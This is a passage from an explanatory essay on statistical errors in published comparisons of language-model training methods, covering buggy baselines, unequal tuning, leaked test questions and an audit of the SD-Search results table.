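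The optimizer bug accounts for nearly all of the drop in scores. The evidence that the averaging bug lowered them is weaker. Fixing it added 0.8 points by itself and 0.6 points when the optimizer bug was also fixed, but neither gain has a t-statistic of 2.78, the threshold for significance with three runs per configuration.

Limozin and colleagues then trained the corrected SFT models further with RL and compared them with five mixed-policy methods on six mathematics tests and three tests of science and general knowledge. The methods shared a starting model and a training set of about 46,000 problems. The scores for the newer methods come from their developers' papers, with Limozin and colleagues' own reproductions in brackets.

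| Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Corrected SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 (46.3) | 57.8 (58.0) |
| ReLIFT | incomplete (48.8) | 59.5 (56.2) |

On the mathematics tests, the corrected two-stage method beat all five newer methods. ReLIFT's developers published scores for five of the six tests, which average 52.3, against 59.6 for the two-stage method. The gap was wider with Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, where the two-stage method averaged 43.7 and the best newer method 21.5. Three of the newer methods' Llama scores come from papers that used a simpler prompt, so those comparisons can't separate the effect of the method from that of the prompt.

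The reproductions are the weakest part of the study. Limozin and colleagues retrained only LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one seed each, and both scored below their published mathematics results. LUFFY scored 3.8 points lower, a gap as large as the two-stage method's lead over SRFT, so differences between laboratories can be as large as the effect being measured. However, the two-stage method also beats the higher published scores.

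SRFT still leads by 2.6 points outside mathematics. About three-quarters of that lead comes from GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions on which SRFT scored 46.4% and the two-stage method 40.6%. A score from a single pass over 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this lead is uncertain as well.

The methods also differed in how much computation they used. Limozin and colleagues estimate that LUFFY used 6.7 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and ReLIFT 8.8 × 10¹⁹. By their formula, the full two-stage method, with 500 steps of RL, used roughly 14 × 10¹⁹, and the extra computation could explain some of its advantage. But a version with only 50 steps used 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations and still averaged 55.6 in mathematics, ahead of every newer method.

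The study could not confirm how every baseline was trained. ReLIFT's developers used a framework affected by the DeepSpeed bug but did not release their configuration, and HPT's developers do not describe their SFT settings. The study also does not rule out that mixed-policy training would help if it started from a properly fine-tuned model. However, it removes the evidence that these methods can replace the two-stage approach.

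### An untrained model with an undervalued score

When a study compares a model before and after training, the baseline is the untrained model. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that reported large gains from RL, some of them with rewards that carried no information. In most of these papers, the untrained model scored well below what its developers or independent testers had measured. In several cases the trained model did no better than a properly tested untrained one. They suspected that training had mainly taught the models to handle the test's format, which can also be done without training by improving the prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings.

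One of the seven papers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and reported a gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Training with correct rewards gained 28.8 points. Before this training, the model scored 49% in that paper but 64% in the standardized tests of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Measured from 64%, the gains would have been about 6 points with random rewards and about 14 with correct rewards.

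A reader challenged this in the comments on the post. Qwen's developers had published a score of 55.4% with four worked examples in the prompt, so 49% without examples seemed believable. Chandak and colleagues replied that the 55.4% is for the full MATH test, not the 500-problem subset, and that two other papers had measured 63.6% and 64.8% on the subset. Those measurements support 64% for the subset but do not fully explain why it is 9 points above the full-test score. If the 500 problems are a random sample of the full test, the two scores should be within about 4 points of each other, so the difference probably also reflects the test settings.

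A more important objection is that a better test set-up might add 15 points to every model, including the trained ones, in which case the gain would be as large as the paper claimed. The four relevant scores are those of the baseline and the trained model under each test set-up.

| | The paper's test set-up | Standardized set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49% | 64% |
| Trained with random rewards | about 70% | not measured |

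Random rewards add 21 points if the trained model would score 85% in the standardized set-up, but only 6 if it would score 70% there too. Subtracting the baseline's 64% in that set-up from the trained model's 70% in a different one confounds the effects of training and the test set-up, just as the mixed-policy studies confounded the newer methods with their framework. Chandak and colleagues could not fill in the missing score because, as far as they knew, nobody had released the trained models. They accepted that evaluating everything in one set-up would be better, and the reader concluded that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

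They also acknowledge that it is not fully fair to compare a trained model without worked examples in its prompt with an untrained model that has them. They reply that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt change that requires no training. Both comparisons are legitimate. Using the same prompt for both models measures what training adds in a fixed set-up, while giving examples only to the untrained model tests whether training is worth doing at all.

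An error in the untrained model's score changes the ratio of two trained models' gains, but not the difference between them. Correct rewards beat random ones by 28.8 − 21.4 = 7.4 points regardless of the error, because the baseline cancels in the subtraction. However, random rewards achieve 74% of the gain from correct rewards if the untrained model scores 49%, but only about 45% if it scores 64%. The claim that random rewards nearly match correct ones therefore depends on the baseline.

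The number of attempts can create a gap in the same way. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is correct. In Miller's uniform case, the expected pass@k is k / (k + 1), so a model scores 50% with one attempt and 89% with eight. An unchanged model would therefore appear to gain 39 points if it had one attempt in the first test and eight in the second. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe unequal attempts as a recurring pattern in published comparisons.

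Tu and colleagues retested widely used models with the same grader, number of attempts and test versions, and several reported gains shrank or disappeared. Their AIME'24 scores differed from the published ones by 7.9 points for STILL-3 and 6.1 for Polaris-7B. Some developers had reported results from one answer per problem and others an average over 32 or 64 answers, so they treat these differences as evidence that scores are sensitive to the set-up. The differences do not show that the original measurements were wrong. Tu and colleagues still consider reinforcement learning effective on tasks with checkable answers.

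### Unequal tuning

SRFT's own baseline had a different handicap from the one in DeepSpeed. Its developers fine-tuned the baseline with a learning rate one-tenth of LUFFY's and twice the batch size. When Limozin and colleagues repeated this, the SFT model averaged 48.3 on the six tests in their table of bug fixes, compared with 53.8 at LUFFY's settings. SRFT itself averages 55.9 on those tests, so its lead over SFT falls from 7.6 points to 2.1. (Against the 49.7 that SRFT's developers had published for their baseline, the lead was 6.2.)

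Researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method than tuning the baseline. Suppose a baseline A and a new method B are identical, and each setting's average score over many runs is normally distributed across settings with an SD of 3 points. The best of 50 settings is on average 2.25 SDs better than a typical one, and the best of five is 1.16 SDs better. If the researchers try 50 settings for B and five for A, B will lead by an average of (2.25 − 1.16) × 3 = 3.3 points. If they use a single typical setting for A, the average lead is 6.7 points.

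Unlike a lucky run, a good learning rate still helps with new seeds and new test questions. B's 3.3-point lead would therefore pass every check for noise, even though B is no better as a method.

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied ten methods that learn from recorded behaviour to do tasks such as moving a simulated robot or playing a video game. For most combinations of method and dataset, they ran about 200 trials, each with different settings. They then checked how many trials would have been enough to find the best scores and the final ranking of the methods.

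On robot-like tasks, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of methods took longer to settle. A researcher who stops when the scores level off may therefore have good models but rank the methods in the wrong order. On video games, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores continued to rise. Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, although the rankings on robot-like tasks can still change after that.

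They also compared the original developers' recommended settings with their own tuned ones on 49 datasets. The method IQL ranked below the method BCQ with the original settings and above it after tuning. Methods run with the default settings of a widely used software library scored 0.47 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 matches the demonstrations. The same methods scored 0.93 when fully tuned. A new method could therefore look almost twice as good as the library's defaults simply because its developers had tuned it.

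Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of the 731 combinations of method and dataset, and in 83% after they removed outlying settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Running more seeds therefore measures the smaller source of variation until both methods are reasonably well tuned, and it can't make up for too small a hyperparameter search.

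Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, gave every method the same search. They compared AdamW, the usual optimizer, with six alternatives on four tasks for diffusion models, which learn to generate text, molecules or images by reversing gradual corruption. The protocol had three steps:

1. Try 100 combinations of settings per optimizer on two of the tasks and 50 on the other two, with each trial running for a fifth of the full training length.
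2. Retrain each optimizer's best combination at full length with three seeds.
3. Report the score at the end of training, never the best score along the way.

No alternative beat AdamW on the text8 language task or on images of faces. On a molecule task, three alternatives won by 0.1% to 0.3%. The only large gains were on news sentences, where the Muon optimizer reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from AdamW's 68.2 to 61.6. Bolatov and colleagues conclude that much of a typical reported gain comes from a poorly tuned baseline. Their results fit that explanation but do not test it directly, because they did not measure how much worse an untuned AdamW would do.

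Their threshold for a difference is also lenient, since they pair the runs by seed and count any difference larger than two standard errors. With three pairs, the t-statistic exceeds 2 in 18% of comparisons between equally good optimizers, so six alternatives would produce about one false difference per task. Some of the tiny differences on molecules could be false, but Muon's lead on news sentences is about 12 standard errors even without pairing. The weakness of that lead is that training stopped after 3% of the length used in earlier work, when the models were still improving.

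A search can still favor one method when every method gets the same number of trials. In Omi and colleagues' study, one method had 12 settings to tune and another had six, so 50 trials cover the second method's options much more thoroughly. The range of values searched can also be too narrow. In ten of Bolatov and colleagues' searches, the best value was at the edge of the range, so a better one may lie outside it. Trials can also take different amounts of time. On the face images, one optimizer took almost three times as long per step as AdamW, so in the same number of hours it would have completed only about a third as many trials. Researchers can at least report the number of trials, the ranges and the rule for choosing a winner for every method, including the baseline.

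### Effects that hold for one base model

Even with the same software, test and tuning, a comparison can depend on which model training starts from. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked several surprising findings about RL, most of which came from Qwen models trained on mathematics. They repeated the experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the change in each model's MATH-500 score, in points.

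| Training signal | Qwen (40.8% before training) | Llama (32.5% before training) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards | +30.2 | +6.1 |
| Majority vote of the model's own answers | +28.6 | +5.2 |
| One selected training problem | +24.4 | −2.2 |
| Random rewards | +16.7 | −5.7 |

Training with random rewards helped Qwen and, if anything, harmed Llama, so the average effect of +5.5 points describes neither model. When a method's effect depends on the base model, the two interact, and the design matrix needs an extra column for the interaction, the product of the method and base-model columns. An experiment with only one base model cannot estimate this interaction, so its result is conditional on that model.

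The two effects of random rewards differ by 22.4 points. The SE of this difference from the choice of questions is about 4 points, if the scores are treated as independent. Wu and colleagues report one score for each combination and don't report the spread between training runs. Scores would have to vary between runs with an SD of more than about 7 points for the difference to fall below two SEs. That would be unusual, although random rewards might well make training less stable.

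Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the model could already do the task, which they measure with pass@k. They argue that weak training signals bring out existing abilities but do not teach new ones. On SynLogic logic puzzles, where both models initially solved almost nothing, training with correct rewards raised Qwen from 1.5% to 42.6% and Llama from 0.8% to 21.0%, while training on a single puzzle left both at about 1%.

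A competing explanation is that Qwen had seen the mathematics questions before. Wu and colleagues found signs of this for the mathematics tests but not for a set of tasks about unfamiliar mathematical operations. Random rewards also helped both models on those tasks, by 26.4 points for Qwen and 8.8 for Llama, so leaked questions can't be the whole explanation. Llama's gain is only about two standard errors if the test has 250 questions, as it appears to, but rewards for wrong answers and for correct formatting produced gains of similar size.

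Prior ability does not fully explain the results either. Before training, Qwen scored 45.2% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 40.8% on MATH-500, yet training with random rewards lowered its BBH score by 12.5 points. BBH also differs from MATH-500 because Wu and colleagues trained on SynLogic puzzles for all their logic tests, so any gains on BBH had to carry over from a different kind of question.

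The two models differ in more than prior ability. The Qwen model is a base model, which has only learned to predict text, while the Llama model has also been trained to follow instructions. The developer, the pretraining data and the instruction training all change together, so comparing Qwen and Llama alone cannot show which of them matters. Comparing tasks within one model avoids this problem and provides better evidence for Wu and colleagues' explanation.

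To support a claim about base models in general, an analysis has to treat the base model as a random factor and compute the SE from how much the effect varies between models. The two effects of random rewards, +16.7 and −5.7, have an SD of 15.8 points, so their average has an SE of 11.2. With only two models, a 95% interval extends 12.7 SEs, or about 142 points, to either side, which is far beyond any possible change in score. Results from two models can disprove the claim that a method always helps, but they provide almost no information about its effect on a third.

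## Checking a published comparison by hand

A reader can look for signs of many of these mistakes in a results table without rerunning anything. *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail for a full check. The paper trains language models to answer questions using a search engine. Reinforcement learning for this task usually rewards only the final answer, so the model gets no feedback on individual searches. SD-Search adds a training signal from the model itself. During training, the model also sees the searches from a group of attempts at the same question, along with which attempts succeeded, and learns to search as it would have with that knowledge.

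Ma and colleagues trained SD-Search and two earlier methods with five training seeds each, using small Qwen2.5 models. The score is the percentage of answers that match the reference answer exactly, averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Method | What it learns from | Average score, mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|
| SD-Search | Rewards for final answers, plus its own hindsight | 42.8 ± 0.8 |
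| AutoRefine | Rewards for final answers | 40.4 ± 0.8 |
| Thinker | Examples prepared with a much larger model | 42.9 ± 0.7 |

Six questions, in this order, cover most of what can go wrong:

1. What did the researchers repeat: whole training runs, or only tests of finished models?
2. How many times did they repeat it?
3. Is the error bar an SD, an SE or a confidence interval?
4. How many test items are there?
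5. How many variants did the researchers try?
6. Does any run separate the method from everything else that changed?

### The two gaps in the table

Ma and colleagues repeated whole training runs five times per method, including the baselines, so the spread includes run-to-run variance. The figures after the ± are SDs. The SE of SD-Search's lead over AutoRefine is therefore 0.8 × √(2/5) = 0.51 points, and t = 2.4 / 0.51 = 4.7, above the 5% threshold of 2.31 for five runs per method. The p-value is about 0.0015, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from 1.2 to 3.6 points.

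Because the published figures are rounded, t could be anywhere from about 4.3 to 5.3. Misreading the error bar would change t much more. If the 0.8 were an SE, the SE of the lead would be 1.1 points and t would be 2.1, which is not significant.

Ma and colleagues could have called the lead significant. They call it only "consistent" because five seeds are a modest sample, but the t-test's threshold of 2.31 already accounts for the sample size.

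SD-Search trails Thinker by 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.48. The 90% interval extends 0.9 points to either side, so Thinker could be up to 1.0 points better or 0.8 points worse. Ma and colleagues call the two methods "statistically indistinguishable", but the interval is narrow enough to support the more useful claim that the averages are within about one point of each other.

SD-Search leads Thinker by about 3 points on NQ and TriviaQA, whose questions usually take one search, with t above 5 on both. Thinker leads by 4.6 points on 2Wiki, whose questions need several searches, with t = 5.7. The two methods tie in an equally weighted average because their different strengths happen to cancel.

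The SD-Search paper's other claims have less support. The strongest earlier method that learns only from rewards is MR-Search, whose score of 41.4 is taken from the MR-Search paper. If that score is from a single run with the same SD of 0.8, SD-Search's lead of 1.4 points has an SE of 0.9 and is not significant. If it is the mean of five runs, t would be 2.8 and the lead would be significant. For larger models, the SD-Search paper gives no spread over seeds and compares the better of two versions of SD-Search (47.6) with the baselines. The other version, which began from the same kind of starting model as AutoRefine and MR-Search, scored 47.1. Using that score cuts the leads over them from 2.1 and 1.6 points to 1.6 and 1.1.

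### Test items and variants

Bamboogle has only 125 of the 51,713 questions in the seven benchmarks, but it counts for a seventh of the average. SD-Search leads AutoRefine by 6.3 points on Bamboogle, which is 37% of SD-Search's total lead across the seven benchmarks. Without Bamboogle, the average lead is 1.8 points.

Bamboogle also accounts for about 90% of the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the two methods' results on each question have a correlation of 0.5, that choice alone gives the average lead an SE of about 0.7 points. Including the variation from retraining raises the SE to 0.8, and the lead of 2.4 points is still almost three SEs from zero. On Bamboogle alone, the same calculation gives an SE of 4.7 points for a lead of 6.3, so that lead is weak evidence about other questions of the same kind.

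Ma and colleagues also tested 11 altered versions of SD-Search and varied five settings one at a time. They report choosing the new method's settings on a validation subset of two benchmarks. Yet on the seven test benchmarks, each of the five defaults scored highest among the values tried, so a cautious reader may want to know how much selection could have helped the new method.

If each setting had four alternatives, there were about 30 variants in all. If all 30 were equally good, the highest-scoring one would beat their average by about 2 SDs, or 1.6 points, by chance. But the table averages five runs of the chosen variant. If only one of them was the lucky run that led to the choice, the excess in the five-run average is 0.3 points. The lead over AutoRefine would still be 2.1 points, with t = 4.1.

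The number of runs isn't stated for the altered versions, but scores on small test sets can help narrow it down. One run on Bamboogle's 125 questions can only score a multiple of 0.8%, such as 38.4% or 39.2%. One altered version scored 38.7%, so that figure must be an average. It is consistent with five runs, since 242 correct answers out of 625 is 38.72%. Another version of SD-Search scored 40.4%, which can't be an average of five runs (252 correct answers give 40.3% and 253 give 40.5%) but can be an average of two.

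Checks like this can expose reporting errors. According to *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026), Fazekas and Kovács found inconsistent performance figures in about 30 of 100 highly cited papers on medical image processing.

If the altered versions did have five runs each, a drop in score must be at least about 1.2 points to be significant. Five of the 11 drops are smaller, but Ma and colleagues still interpret some of them. For example, they conclude that one part of the method contributes more than another because removing it lowers the score by 1.0 points instead of 0.5. The difference between those two drops is 0.5 points, and its standard error is also 0.5 points.

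### A run that isolates the method

SD-Search differs from AutoRefine in having both an extra training objective and labels that mark attempts as correct or incorrect. A design matrix with only these two methods has identical columns for the two changes, so it cannot separate their effects. One altered version of SD-Search keeps the extra objective but leaves out the labels.

| Method | Score | Constant | Extra objective | Outcome labels |
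|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRefine | 40.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SD-Search without labels | 41.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SD-Search | 42.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix now has rank three. The extra objective adds 1.0 points and the labels add 1.4, each with a standard error of about 0.5 if there were five runs per row. Only the effect of the labels is significant.

Ma and colleagues also trained a version with randomly shuffled labels, which scored 40.5, about the same as AutoRefine. This is the most informative control in the paper. The run used the same software and extra objective as SD-Search and about the same amount of computation, so the gain doesn't come from those.

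Two more details make it less likely that the baseline was handicapped. The retrained AutoRefine and Thinker scored within 0.1 points of their developers' published results. AutoRefine and SD-Search had matching accuracy for the first 50 training steps, before the extra objective switched on, and diverged afterwards. However, SD-Search took 15.5% longer to train, and no run measured what AutoRefine would have gained from the same extra time.

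### How much mathematics the check needs

The check takes three calculations, and most mistakes in published comparisons are errors in one of them. Four common mistakes involve the variance of a weighted sum: confusing an SD with an SE, counting related questions as independent, doing too few runs, and mistaking a wide interval for equality. Reporting the best seed, checkpoint or variant replaces the average with the maximum of several draws. Changing the software or the tuning along with the method gives the design matrix too low a rank to separate their effects.

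Krishnamachari similarly holds that a small set of statistical methods is enough to defend most experimental papers in computing. These are means, standard errors, confidence intervals, t-tests, a few other standard tests, linear regression, and plots for checking whether results follow a normal distribution.

Researchers who train language models disagree about how much linear algebra the work requires. Some say they almost never use 90% of the linear algebra they learned. They think a researcher needs a very good intuition for dot products and the basics of matrix multiplication, which a good tutor can teach in an hour or two. They use basic statistics far more often, because they need it to understand their own results.

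Others reply that good experimenters also rely on informal mathematical intuition. Someone who rarely uses eigenvectors (the directions that a matrix stretches without turning) may be missing useful ideas because they don't understand eigenvectors well. One researcher who knows little mathematics says this hasn't caused much trouble, but that knowing more might reveal what was missing.

For comparing training methods, the evidence mostly favours the first group, since dot products and rank cover nearly everything. The reply has some merit when a design matrix is close to losing rank. In the earlier example of partly overlapping frameworks, the method and framework columns had a correlation of 0.8, so their correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, which are the factors by which it stretches its eigenvectors. The average of 1/1.8 and 1/0.2 is 2.8, which is the factor by which the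 overlap multiplied the variance of the method's effect.

With two factors, their correlation gives the same answer as the eigenvalues. With ten, a column can nearly equal a weighted sum of several others even though no two columns are strongly correlated, so checking pairs of columns would miss a problem that a very small eigenvalue reveals.

### Leaked test questions

A results table can pass every check and still mislead if the model saw the test questions before training began. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such leaks in Qwen2.5 models by giving a model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and letting it continue.

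| Model and test | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

LiveMathBench contains 100 problems released after the Qwen models. Llama's results are a baseline for how often a model can guess the end of a problem, and Qwen's rate on MATH-500 is 14 times as high. Similar tests found leaks in AIME'24 but not in AIME'25, where the model completed none of 30 problems.

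Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether leaked test problems explain why random rewards help Qwen. They randomly generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on another 300, once with five-step and once with ten-step expressions. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Random rewards had clearly raised the model's score on MATH-500, but much of that rise only brought it to the score the untrained model gets without its chat template, the fixed format for conversations.

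The paper also explains how random rewards could bring out memorized answers. The training algorithm, GRPO, discourages a token's probability from moving more than 20% from its old value in one update. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel on average within those limits, and beyond them only a push back towards the old value remains. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and both can act. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit can act, and it pushes the probability up. Memorized answers consist largely of such high-probability tokens.

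The evidence for the leak is very strong, but the evidence that it explains the effect of random rewards is weaker. Besides being new, the arithmetic problems are a different kind of task from MATH-500, and their answers have so many decimals that the researchers replaced the usual right-or-wrong reward with a graded one. In the study of base models described earlier, random rewards also helped Qwen on tasks with unfamiliar operations, where leaks are an unlikely explanation.

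Repeated runs cannot detect a leak, since every run starts from the same model. A method that only made the model more likely to reproduce leaked answers would still win with any number of seeds. SD-Search also trains Qwen2.5 models and tests them on public questions. Its baselines start from the same models, so a leak would distort the comparison only if it helped one method more than another.

### Other problems that a table hides

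A reader also can't see unreported runs, but can estimate how many it would take to produce a result by luck. If SD-Search had no effect, a lead this large for SD-Search would turn up in about one in 1,400 comparisons with five runs per method. Five SD-Search runs take about 60 hours on eight processors, so 1,400 attempts would take more than nine years. Inflating the lead by leaving out bad runs would be much easier. If the five runs in the table were the best of ten, their average would be about 1 point too high and their SD too small.

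Coding errors are invisible when they affect every run of a method, as the DeepSpeed bug did. Agreement with published scores offers some protection, unless the earlier researchers used the same faulty software.

An SD can also hide the shape of the distribution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style guide, warns that scores in this field are often skewed, with occasional extreme results, and recommends bootstrap intervals, but a bootstrap adds little with only five runs. The SD does rule out a collapse among the published runs. No score in a group of five can be more than 4/√5 ≈ 1.8 SDs from the mean, so every SD-Search run was within 1.4 points of 42.8. But five runs can miss an occasional collapse. Publishing the individual scores takes little effort and shows readers more than a mean and an SD do.

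Finally, the test may measure the wrong thing. Ma and colleagues show three methods' answers to a question about the date of a medieval duke's death. Thinker's model answered "1426" and SD-Search's answered "21 January 1426". Only the full date counts as correct, although a user might accept either. If one method tends to give less precise answers, exact matching will penalize it in every run.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see whether they measure the abilities they are meant to. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that discusses this review, notes that 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions were easy to obtain. Adding more questions chosen this way makes the result more precise, but only for that kind of question.

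### How often papers allow the check

Most papers give too little information for an audit like this one. Williams recently reviewed five papers for a leading conference and found that only one compared its models satisfactorily. Five papers are a tiny sample, but larger reviews have had similar results.

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference, 126 on classifying images and 221 on segmentation (outlining structures such as tumours). More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test.

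They then estimated, for each paper, the probability that the top-ranked method was no better than the runner-up. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. A rough calculation shows why the probability is often so high. The typical classification paper had 500 test images and a lead of one percentage point. If the two models disagree on 10% of the images, the standard error of the lead is 1.4 points, and the probability that the leader is no better is about 24%.

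A claim with a 24% chance of being wrong is still probably right, so these figures do not mean that 86% of the claims are false. The estimates depend on how often two models agree, which the papers rarely report, so Christodoulou and colleagues used typical values from other data. Higher and lower values led to the same conclusion. The calculation covers only the variation from the choice of test images, and adding the variation between training runs would make the results look worse.

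Reviews of language research give similar numbers. *Tacet* (2026), which presents a programming language for tracking statistical tests, cites a 2018 review of 180 experimental papers, of which only 63 checked significance and 36 used a correct test. It also cites a review of 769 machine-translation papers from 2010 to 2020, in which the yearly share that tested significance never exceeded 65% and fell sharply after 2016. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

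Weak baselines are common too. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from network data. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly lower than it had in an earlier paper.

That figure probably overstates the problem. Ritzert did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the papers contain about 31 results each. Even if every comparison were fair and there were no true differences, the chance of at least one significantly low score in 31 would be 54%. Comparing each score with the best one published elsewhere makes low scores look even more common. The size of the gaps is better evidence. In 38.5% of cases, using the best published score would have closed at least half the distance between the method and the best result on that dataset. The problem was less common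 on a set of benchmarks with a maintained public leaderboard, where researchers can easily look up a strong baseline.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared 1,702 pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards to see whether leads hold across tasks. Oh used three criteria: the model with the better average had to win more than 60% of the tasks, lead by more than 0.2 SDs of the task-by-task differences, and stay ahead without its best fifth of the tasks. In about half the pairs, the leader failed at least one criterion. SD-Search meets all three against AutoRefine, since it leads on all seven benchmarks by an average of 1.2 SDs.

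A lead that fails a statistical test can still be real, because a model can be better on average while losing on many tasks. More than 30% of abstracts at major conferences claim "state-of-the-art" results, and Oh objects that this wording suggests a broader advantage than a higher average. Oh points out that a 2006 paper had already described how researchers misused or omitted statistical tests, and concludes that conferences need to set rules.

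NeurIPS, a large conference, already has a checklist, which *ARA* (2026) reproduces. Under the checklist, authors should state what varies between the results behind an error bar and whether the bar is an SD or an SE. Such details helped make the SD-Search table easy to check. Williams objects that the checklist mainly covers each method's error bar, which leaves out the benefit of pairing.

### The same errors in psychology

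Psychology had a similar crisis in the 2010s, when researchers could not reproduce many published results. In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues compare the errors that caused it with those in machine learning. Psychologists often looked for small effects with few participants and noisy measurements, as machine-learning researchers do with few runs and small test sets. In both fields, a low-powered study that finds a significant effect will usually exaggerate it.

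Psychologists could also decide, after seeing the results, which data to exclude and which outcomes to analyse. Machine-learning researchers have similar freedom in choosing seeds, settings and benchmarks, though they aim to beat the previous best score rather than to reach statistical significance. Hullman and colleagues add that claims in both fields are often hard to refute because authors do not disclose all the sources of variation.

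Machine learning may be better placed than psychology to avoid a replication crisis, because its purpose is to make predictions that hold on new data and its researchers already look for ways in which models fail. Experiments are also easier to repeat when they require computers rather than new participants. But it is risky to borrow another field's methods without understanding their limits. Significance tests were standard practice in psychology throughout its crisis, and researchers tried different analyses to reach the 5% threshold. A conference that required p < 0.05 for every claim could create the same incentive. If papers had to include the score of every run and the result on every question, readers could do the tests themselves.
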